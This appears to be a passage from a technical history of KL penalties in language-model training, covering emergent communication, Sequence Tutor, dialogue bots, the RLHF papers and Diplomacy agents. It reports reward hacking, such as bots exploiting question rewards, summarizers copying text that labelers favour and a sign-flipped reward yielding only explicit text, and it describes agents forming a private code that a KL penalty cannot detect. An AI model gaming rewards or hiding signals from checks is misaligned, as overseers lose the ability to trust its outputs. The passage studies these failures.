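The table gives results for pairs of similar scenes. The fixed listener, which is the same for every speaker, is a network trained beforehand on human captions chosen to tell two scenes apart. The reranker is a speaker that samples 20 captions from the frozen captioner and learns only which one to send.

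| Speaker | Message log-probability | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward training | −8.6 to −8.7 | 77–78% | 73–77% | 77–78% |
| Reward training, no KL term | −442.0 | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward training with KL term | −11.75 | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Reward training with captioning updates, weight 0.1 | −18.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reward training with captioning updates, weight 1 | −10.7 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
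| Best reranker | −10.0 | 83% | 84% | 86% |

A speaker trained from scratch, without any human data, reached 98% with its own listener and 50% with people, who could only guess.

The KL term removed nearly all of the structural drift. For one scene, the speaker trained without it repeated the word "camping", while the speaker trained with it wrote that Mike was sitting on the tent, which is good English but wrong about where he sat. The term also reduced semantic drift, since the model conditioned on the target assigned the messages a log probability of −10.8 with the term and −279.6 without it.

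People's understanding improved less than these figures suggest, from 62% to 69%. That seven-point gain is about two standard errors, assuming the 400 judgements per speaker were independent. The penalized speaker still did worse than the original captioner, which scored 77 to 78%. On these numbers, people would have understood the speaker better without reward training.

That last comparison is less secure, because Lazaridou and colleagues collected the human judgements in three sessions, with the speakers with and without the KL term in one and the captioner and the rerankers in another. Some of the gap between 69% and 78% may therefore come from differences between the sessions, and there was no such gap with the fixed listener. The KL speaker had also learned little of the task, since its success with its own listener was only one or two points above the captioner's.

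The comparison with the reranker has a different problem. The reranker sees both scenes, so it can pick a caption that mentions what sets the target apart. The KL speaker sees only the target, because it started from a captioner that takes a single image. The reranker's 17-point lead over the KL speaker therefore combines the benefit of leaving the captioner frozen with the benefit of seeing the second scene.

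Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained some speakers with the fixed listener, much as the negotiation researchers had used a frozen partner. The KL speaker's success rate with people rose to 75%, close to the original captioner's but no higher. The best reranker reached 87%. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the same set-up could learn from human rewards, and cite the RLHF work of Ziegler and colleagues.

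### Private meanings for true captions

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds by having a reranker choose only from the human captions of the target scene, up to five per scene. Every message it sent was therefore fluent English and true of the target.

When reward training changed only the component that picks the caption, people scored 92% and the co-trained listener 88%. When training could also change the speaker's image-recognition network, people scored 90% and the listener 92%. When it could change both agents' image networks, people's score fell to 88% and the listener's rose to 96%.

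In one case, the speaker sent the caption "Mike has a hat" although Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the image had darker pixels. A choice among five captions can carry up to ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, which is enough for such a code because the listener needs only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to tell two scenes apart.

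A KL penalty on wording cannot detect a private code between speaker and listener, because it compares only the speaker's message probabilities with those of the reference policy. If a person who doesn't know the code replaces the trained listener, success falls but the KL divergence stays the same. Helpful and coded choices can also receive the same penalty. If the reference policy gives five captions equal probability, always sending one of them gives a KL divergence of ln 5 nats, whether that caption names a visible difference between the scenes or works as a secret signal. A large penalty weight β can suppress both by forcing the speaker to use captions at the reference policy's rates, but it cannot remove the secret signals and keep the helpful choices.

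People's success in this test fell by only four points, to 88%, which is still better than the 81% they achieved when the speaker picked true captions at random. The private code mostly added to the trained listener's success. But a team that checked only its own agents' success and the quality of their English would see excellent results on both while people understood less.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, found that meanings can also shift when an agent chooses from a fixed list of sentences. In their strategy game, an instructor picks one of 500 common human-written instructions and an executor carries it out. After joint training, the pair used some instructions in ways that did not match their English meaning.

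They explain how this can happen with a toy game. The instructor sees one of two shapes and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor presses a button. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the correct instruction, and θ_E the probability that the executor follows it literally. The pair succeeds if both use the words normally or both reverse them, so the expected reward is

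θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

The instructor gets more reward for normal usage when θ_E is above one half, and the executor gets more reward for reversed usage when θ_I is below one half. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas prove that the pair ends up with reversed meanings whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1. An executor that starts out mostly right, with θ_E = 0.6, can still learn that "push red" means blue if its instructor starts at θ_I = 0.3.

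Their remedy is to train one executor with several instructors that have different tasks. In the toy game, a second instructor needs the opposite button for each shape. If both instructors start alike and the executor starts above one half, the reversed code never takes over. They report that training on several tasks also reduced drift in the strategy game. Unlike a penalty on the speaker's wording, this remedy acts on the listener.

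### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither a fixed reference policy nor further updates on human data. Seeded iterated learning starts from a model trained on human data and then works in rounds, which run as follows in the translation game:

1. Copy the French-to-English network, called the student, and the English-to-German network. The copy of the student is the teacher.
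2. Train the two copies together on the task for a few thousand steps. The teacher gets better at the task, and its English drifts a little.
3. Have the teacher translate training sentences, and train the student to imitate these translations for a few hundred steps.
4. Let the student's German partner adjust to the student's English, and begin the next round.

The idea comes from research on how human languages become more regular as each generation learns from the last. A learner that sees only a limited sample picks up regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions, so the student should acquire most of the teacher's skill and drop some of its strange usage. In most rounds, a language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's.

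The main alternative in these experiments was supervised self-play, which mixes supervised updates on human data into reward training, as in the training of the negotiation agents. The last column of the table gives the share of English messages that let a separate network pick the right photo out of 20.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Photo found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
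| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept the English score where it started. With supervised self-play, improving one score lowered the other, though with a weight of 1 it scored within a point of seeded iterated learning on German and slightly better on both measures of English.

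Lu and colleagues also tried restarting every student from the original imitation model, which made that model more like a fixed reference, but the task score soon stopped improving. When they instead ended the rounds early and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score dropped sharply, so the protection lasted only while the rounds continued.

They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. People who could see the French original preferred the output of seeded iterated learning to that of supervised self-play in 63% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to establish which was better. Those who saw only the English preferred human captions to the output of seeded iterated learning almost every time.

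The scores in the table come from the point in training where the German was best, so they do not show a problem that appeared later. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues report that the English of supervised self-play collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. A higher weight on the human data delayed the collapse but lowered the task score. At about the time of the collapse, the supervised updates and the task reward began to push the network's parameters in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect this conflict arises because the human data came from talks and the task used photo captions, but have not established the mechanism.

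Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it gave much lower probability to human translations than supervised self-play did. Its own sentences were still highly probable under a language model. The KL divergence between an agent and human text can therefore be small in one direction and large in the other.

The follow-up paper combines the methods by adding supervised updates to the teacher's training. The combination avoided the collapse and finished with the highest English score, at a similar German score. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as supervised self-play.

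## From KL control to the standard RLHF term, 2016 to 2022

The documented origin of the KL penalty in RLHF is control theory, not the work on negotiation and emergent communication. Researchers tried it on melody generation and then on chatbots, and OpenAI adopted it for large language models in 2019. OpenAI mostly kept its first models close to a general language model, but from 2020 it used a reference policy trained on examples of the task.

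### KL control and Sequence Tutor

In KL control, an approach from control theory, an agent seeks reward but is penalized for the KL divergence of its policy from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues trace the approach to Emanuel Todorov (2007), Hilbert Kappen and colleagues (2012) and others. The prior doesn't have to come from human data. Of two earlier methods, Ψ-learning used the agent's own policy from the previous round of training, which made each change gradual, and G-learning used a uniform policy, which treats all actions alike.

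In November 2016, Jaques and colleagues proposed using a network trained on data as the prior. Their system, Sequence Tutor, started with a recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. This network produced dull melodies, and 63.3% of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The team built a reward from a composition textbook's rules, such as staying in key, repeating motifs and not repeating single notes too often. They knew that these rules were an incomplete description of good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference policy and maximized E[r]/c − KL(π, π_ref) over whole melodies.

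The optimum given earlier, π_ref · exp(r/β), covers a single choice. In a melody, a note can earn nothing itself but lead to rewarded notes later. Two linked equations account for this:

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + ln π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp( Ψ(s, a) )

Here, s is the melody so far, and s′ is the melody after adding note a. The sum runs over all possible notes, and the best policy plays each note with probability proportional to exp(Ψ).

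Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to play A or B next, and neither earns a reward. After A, the reference policy has a 10% chance of playing a note with r/c = 2, and after B no reward is possible. Then V is ln(0.9 + 0.1 · e²) ≈ 0.49 after A and 0 after B, so the best policy plays A 62% of the time. If the reference policy had only a 0.1% chance of playing the rewarded note, the best policy would play A just over 50% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages both unlikely individual steps and plans that depend on an unlikely later step.

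Sequence Tutor cut the share of excessively repeated notes to 0.03% or less in all three versions tested. In the two better versions, the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to about 75%. A network trained on the rules alone, without the reference policy, played notes that were about as typical of the songs as random ones. Their average log-probability under the reference policy was −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 38, the same as choosing at random among the network's 38 actions.

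People on Mechanical Turk compared pairs of melodies and rated all three versions significantly above the original network. They didn't hear the network trained on the rules alone, so their ratings support combining the rules with the reference policy but don't show how much the reference policy contributed. One of the two better versions lacked the penalty's entropy term, so it rewarded only likelihood under the reference policy. Listeners rated it about as highly as the version with the full KL penalty, perhaps because the team restored some variety by sampling its notes at random.

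How much of a habit survived depended on how strongly the reward opposed it. The reward subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note. With c = 0.5, that equals 200 nats, probably far more than any preference in the reference policy. A unique highest note added only 3 points, and melodies with one became slightly less common.

The team also applied the method to chemical formulas, with a reward for valid, drug-like molecules. Valid formulas rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues explain that these molecules score well on other parts of the reward and that carbon is already very common in the data. A KL penalty does little to prevent a shortcut that is also likely under the reference policy.

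### Chatbots trained on recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to open-ended chat. They trained more than 40 chat networks on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them online, and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. New bots then learned from this fixed record without talking to anyone during training.

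Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. With 20,000 possible words to choose from, some estimates will be far too high by accident, and taking the maximum selects them. An agent learning from a fixed record cannot correct these errors by trying the overrated words and finding that they earn little. A KL penalty keeps it near words that people plausibly use, for which the record provides better evidence. Jaques and colleagues adopted the penalty mainly for this reason, although they also wanted realistic language.

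The reward combined signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and the number of times the user typed "ha". It also gave the bot points for its own questions, half a point for a question word and half for a question mark, regardless of what the user did.

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The table gives their average ratings. The sampling bot draws candidate words from the reference policy and picks the one with the highest estimated reward, but has no KL penalty.

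| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 |
| Sampling from the reference | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 |

The bots with a KL penalty did significantly better as a group. The gap between 11.91 and 14.67 may be too small, because the five published ratings for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, not 11.91. The other totals match their parts to within rounding, so the Q-learning row probably contains a misprint. All the scores are low, however, and even the best total averages less than 3 out of 7 per scale.

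Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and filled every message to the 30-token limit. One message included the phrase "where did you say to me?". The bots with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became cheerful and polite, which had apparently drawn positive reactions in the recorded chats. Their politeness did not always fit the conversation. One bot answered a compliment with "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think."

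The KL penalty changed how bots exploited the reward more than whether they did. The team also used the penalty when training bots on one part of the reward at a time. The bot rewarded only for questions still exploited this reward easily, but in better English. Its fluency rating of 4.31 was the highest of any bot, and its total of 14.71 was as good as that of the best bot trained on the full reward.

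The sampling bot's low score is surprising because, in the emergent communication experiments, the best speaker was one that chose among samples from a frozen captioner. Jaques and colleagues attribute the low score to the network that ranked the candidate words, which had drifted so far from ordinary language during training that its estimates for ordinary words were no longer realistic. Sampling from a human-trained model therefore helps only if the model that chooses among the samples scores them accurately.

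According to a footnote in the paper, the trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the reference policy did, but their quality ratings were no better. The authors suspect that their rewards missed much of what makes a conversation good. Judged by quality ratings, the KL penalty mostly prevented reward training from making the bot worse.

### The penalty enters RLHF

OpenAI's first language models trained on human preferences followed later in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues wrote, "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". The 2017 paper is Sequence Tutor, and the 2019 paper is the one on chat.

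The other half of the method, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, came from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and simulated robots. That work may not have used a KL penalty, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* found no mention of one, though they had only skimmed the paper. Those tasks also involved no pretrained language model whose fluency an agent could lose.

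Ziegler and colleagues gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, either in a positive tone or with vivid description, and two were to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, and the team fitted a reward model r to their choices. Reward training then maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

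where x is the prompt, y is the output and ρ is the reference policy. For the summaries, ρ was GPT-2 as it came from pretraining, and for the continuations it was GPT-2 after further training on novels.

In both cases, the team first lowered ρ's sampling temperature, which made it favour likely words more strongly. For news summaries, they set the temperature to 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The reference policy therefore exaggerated common human choices before any reward training.

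### Setting β

A fixed β gave inconsistent results. Training runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. For the continuation tasks, the team therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

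If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the divergence is 15, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 batches to double, so a single unusual batch has little effect.

The KL targets were 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token, since each continuation had 24 tokens. At a divergence of 10 nats, a continuation sampled from the trained policy is typically about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under that policy as under the original one.

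For summaries, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. If one news summary scores one standard deviation above another, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing it rather than the other by exp(1/0.1), again about 22,000. For Reddit, the factor is about 300 trillion. Training may not get that close to the optimum, but with β this small, the policy can move far from the reference policy wherever the reward model scores other outputs higher.

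### What happened without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by removing it in an experiment where the reward was an automatic classifier's score of how positive a text was. Without the penalty, the model responded to unrelated passages from novels with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text as 99.97% positive.

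They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety alone. The outputs were slightly more varied but still gibberish, and their classifier score was the same. The part of the KL penalty that rewards likelihood under the reference policy must therefore have kept the text readable. This fits the translation experiments of Lu and colleagues, where the likelihood term helped and the entropy term hurt.

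For the continuation tasks, the team asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original in 88% of cases for positive tone and 86% for description.

A programming error that reversed the sign of the reward provided a more revealing test. Training then favored whatever text the labelers rated worst. This alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also affected the sign of the KL term so that the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon produced only such continuations, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

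The penalty worked as intended in that run, and the text remained fluent, but what the model wrote depended on the reward. A model trained on web pages and novels assigns some probability to explicit passages, and a strong enough reward could make them the only output.

### Copying and truthfulness in summaries

The summarizers show a less extreme version of this. Models that went straight from pretraining to reward training learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in those of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues saw this as a sign of trouble, because checking for copied text is a quick way to judge accuracy and some labelers may have checked little else.

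The table shows how often each kind of summary opened with the first three words of its source, and how many of 30 summaries the authors judged accurate.

| Summary | Same opening: Reddit | Same opening: news | Accurate: Reddit | Accurate: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Reward training from GPT-2 | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 | 29 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 | 19 |
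| Imitation, then reward training | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 | 20 |
| Written by people | 0.6% | 5.1% | – | – |

The penalty did not prevent copying because the reference policy already copied occasionally. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the copied summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and training made them more common. Each copied sentence also looks human, since it is fluent English usually written by a person, although people rarely summarize by copying.

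Starting from a model trained to imitate human summaries cut the share of copied sentences from 71% to 6% for Reddit and from 98% to 30% for news. The method starts training at the reference policy, so the imitation model was presumably also the reference for these models. If so, this is the clearest evidence in the paper that the choice of reference affects how a model behaves. It isn't a clean test, because the starting point changed too, and each model trained with its own set of human labels.

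The models closer to human style were also less truthful. They often swapped names or combined sentences into false statements, whereas copied sentences usually stayed true. The people who wrote the original summaries were presumably trying to be accurate, but the imitation models learned their phrasing better than their accuracy. Thirty summaries per model is a small sample, but a difference of 26 to 11 is unlikely to be due to chance.

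### The supervised model becomes the reference

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the imitation model the standard reference in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The result was a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, written π^SFT. Reward training started from this model, and the penalty now measured departure from it. OpenAI's public account, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes the penalty as an incentive to "remain close to the supervised initialization."

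Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They leave out the third purpose given in 2019, which was to keep the text coherent. Their labelers compared summaries on overall quality, so the reward model itself could now learn to penalize incoherent text.

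The team also supervised the labelers more closely, with detailed instructions and regular feedback, so that labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. These results can't be attributed to the new reference policy alone, because the team also changed the model size, the data collection and the labelers' training.

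These results also mean that the reference policy was no longer a target. Training was meant to move the policy away from the reference where people wanted something better. Labelers gave the top overall score to 23% of human summaries, 20% of those by the larger imitation model and 45% of those by the model with reward training.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether likelihood under the SFT model could predict which summary people prefer. When both summaries came from reward-trained models, it predicted the preferred one no more than half the time, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Staying close to the reference may help a model avoid failures, but closeness is a poor guide to which of two good summaries is better. The penalty's weight still mattered, because models that optimized the reward too hard produced summaries that people liked less. Later work studied this failure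 in detail.

### How the penalty reaches each token

The reward model scores only a finished text, while the penalty is easy to divide among tokens. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ ln( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Suppose the policy gives the first token of a three-token text a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.2. The log ratio for that token is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. Both give the second token 0.5, so its log ratio is 0. The policy gives the third 0.3 and the reference policy gives it 0.6, so its log ratio is -0.69 nats. The total is 0.41 nats, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the text's reward by 0.04 points.

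A single token, or even a whole text, can therefore receive a small bonus instead of a penalty. The penalty is guaranteed to be zero or more only on average over the policy's own outputs. Because each token has its own penalty, the training signal also directly indicates where a text departed from the reference policy.

Because the KL penalty is summed over tokens, it also tends to grow with the length of the text. If a policy diverges from the reference by 0.2 nats per token, the penalty is 9.6β for a 48-token summary and 96β for a 480-token answer. The same β therefore restricts a model more tightly on longer texts, unless the reward grows too.

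OpenAI's teams optimized this combined reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO measures this movement from the policy just before the update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead always measures the distance from the same frozen reference.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the same method to train a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The contractors also ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt to train the reward model. When the team trained the language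 model against this reward model, they added "a per-token KL penalty from the SFT model" to limit over-optimization of the reward model, the only purpose they give.

By now the reference policy was trained on a different kind of human data. The earlier projects used songs, novels and Reddit summaries that people had written for their own reasons, while the contractors wrote answers to show how they thought an assistant should respond. OpenAI had chosen these contractors with a screening test, partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs, and had asked them to consider whether an answer was truthful. A penalty toward a model trained on their answers can therefore preserve some norms of conduct that they deliberately followed. But these are the norms of a small group following a company's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have aligned the model with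 human values in general.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons cover the whole procedure, including the contractors' answers and the reward model, so they don't show what the KL penalty contributed. The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which concerns whether a model's statements match its beliefs. The researchers had no way to observe those beliefs.

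### Pretraining updates and the negotiation agents

Reward training made InstructGPT models do worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, despite the penalty. There are two likely reasons. The reference policy was the SFT model, so the penalty couldn't restore skills that had already weakened while GPT-3 learned to imitate the contractors. The penalty also applied only to the model's answers to training prompts, which were customers' requests and included few tasks like those in the tests.

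Ouyang and colleagues therefore mixed in updates on the text from GPT-3's original training. The full objective is

E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ ln π(z) ]

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the added term. The updates greatly reduced the losses on public tests and barely changed labelers' preferences. They may have had a cost. The smallest model trained this way was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, on a test built around common misconceptions. It was the only exception to a general improvement, so this is weak evidence that a pull toward internet text also restores its errors.

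These updates resemble the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues mixed into the reward training of their negotiation agents. The negotiation agents imitated people doing the same task, so their updates could preserve how people bargain as well as how they write. InstructGPT's updates used pretraining text from the internet to protect general skills. That text contains few examples of how an assistant should treat a user. Such examples influenced reward training through the SFT model and the KL penalty instead. Ouyang and colleagues don't present their updates as a development of the negotiation work, and similar problems could easily have led both teams to the same solution.

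### Which links the papers document

The citations for the KL term form a short chain. The 2019 chat paper by Jaques and colleagues builds on Sequence Tutor and the literature on KL control. Ziegler and colleagues credit both the chat paper and Sequence Tutor. Stiennon and colleagues credit the chat paper for the penalty and describe their overall approach as similar to Ziegler's. Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows Ziegler's and Stiennon's. By 2023, the penalty was common enough that *SLiC-HF*, which proposes an alternative to RLHF's reinforcement learning step, calls it typical.

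None of these citations leads to the negotiation agents or to emergent communication. The chat paper and Ziegler and colleagues cite no work from either field. Stiennon and colleagues cite a pretraining paper by Mike Lewis but not his negotiation paper. They also cite neither He and colleagues nor Havrylov and Titov, whose 2017 KL term has the same form as theirs. The InstructGPT paper's discussion of related work mentions none of them either.

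The negotiation agents could not have influenced Sequence Tutor, which appeared seven months earlier. The later papers don't cite the negotiation work, but it could still have influenced them through conversation or general awareness of the field. The only documented connection runs in the other direction. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues, who worked on emergent communication, cited Ziegler and colleagues when they suggested training their speakers on human rewards.

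## Diplomacy, 2021 to 2022: planning held near human play

Researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in late 2021) used a KL penalty to keep agents for the board game Diplomacy close to human play. RLHF applies the penalty only during training, but these agents also applied one during play, in the search that picked each move. They used it both to predict other players' moves and to choose their own. The last of these agents, Cicero, negotiated with people in English. Its KL penalty covered only moves, and other methods controlled its messages.

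### Seven players and no enforcement

Each player controls one European power and starts with three or four units. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, and a player wins by controlling 18 of those centers. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit, including another player's. If two sides have equal support, usually nobody moves. A player therefore makes little progress alone and needs help from people who are also trying to win.

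In the full game, players negotiate in private pairs before they write their orders, and no rule makes them keep their promises. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through moves. Most games end without an outright winner. For those games, the researchers squared each player's supply center count and divided it by the sum of everyone's squares to get a score. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, they score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. Seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

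Self-play works well in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without human data. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among a limited set of candidate actions, and training adjusts its networks toward the result. In a variant between France and Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against five strong players, including the top-ranked one, or 78% after a correction for luck.

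The seven-player game adds a coordination problem. Suppose two allies want to take a region. One must move in and the other must order support for exactly that move. It may not matter who does which, but if both move in they block each other, and if both order support nobody attacks. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, just as a country can settle on driving on the left or the right.

The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot, which Jonathan Gray and colleagues built in 2020, searches among moves from an imitation policy. The human-started agent trained through self-play much as DORA did, but it started with networks trained on human games, and its candidate actions came from a frozen imitation policy throughout training.

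| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% when playing alone against six copies of the other. If DORA were simply a weak player, the lone SearchBot would have done well. Even DORAs from two separate training runs did badly when playing with each other, which suggests that self-play reaches a different equilibrium each time.

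Starting from human data helped a lot, but the benefit faded with more training. The agent that started from human data scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. When training could also change the network that proposed actions, the score after 300,000 updates was only 18.6%. Freezing that network limits the agent to actions that people might take, but the agent can still learn to favor the least human of them.

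### A KL penalty inside tree search

Jacob and colleagues presented a remedy called piKL in December 2021. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go. This method simulates many continuations of a game. In each position, it next explores the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

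Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, τ(a) is the move's probability under a reference policy, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. Early on, the search tries moves that the reference policy favors. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search keeps trying the move only if its results are good. The program then plays each move with a probability proportional to n(a).

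As Jacob and colleagues explain, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that these proportions approximately maximize the expected result minus λ · KL(τ, π). For a fixed number of simulations, a larger c means a larger λ. Tree search was therefore already using a KL penalty, though AlphaZero's reference policy comes from self-play. With a reference policy trained on human games, the same search stays near human play.

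Jacob and colleagues tried this with Maia, a set of chess models that imitate online players of a given rating, and with a Go model trained on professional games. They ran 50 simulations per move. At the best settings, the share of human moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100 to 1199, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals.

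These gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points, and the search also made the models much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the plain imitation model and still predicted people better. This is probably because good players plan ahead, so a model that plans a little resembles them more than one that only imitates their choices. But at the lowest value of c tested, which lets the search stray furthest, predictions were worse than without any search.

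### How piKL plans a turn

Ordinary tree search doesn't work for games like Diplomacy, where the best order depends on orders that the other players have not yet revealed. Jacob and colleagues therefore added the penalty to hedge, an established algorithm for finding equilibria. Their version treats every player in the game, including the agent itself, as someone who tries to maximize

u(π_i, π_others) − λ · KL(π_i, τ_i)

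where u is player i's expected score and τ_i is the imitation policy's prediction for that player, called the anchor policy. For each turn, the algorithm works as follows:

1. An imitation policy trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a complete set of orders for all the player's units.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates each player's final score after any combination of these actions.
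3. The algorithm repeatedly samples an action for every player from that player's current policy. For each action a, it keeps a running average Q(a) of the score the action would have earned against the others' sampled actions.
4. After each round, it updates every player's policy so that π(a) is proportional to exp( (Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ is a number that shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on.
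5. At the end, it averages each player's policies over all rounds, and the agent draws its action from its own average.

Once κ is close to zero, the formula in step 4 becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same optimum as for any KL-penalized reward. Unlike the reward in RLHF, Q(a) changes during the process because it depends on the other players' policies, which also change in every round. Jacob and colleagues prove that the process converges to an equilibrium in which each player's policy is the best available, given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor.

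If the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, this becomes what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make worse ones less often. The human anchor adds information about which good and bad moves people tend to choose.

The algorithm's choices depend heavily on λ. Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80% of the time, but the second has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the algorithm still picks the first action 71% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so less than 3% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 practically never.

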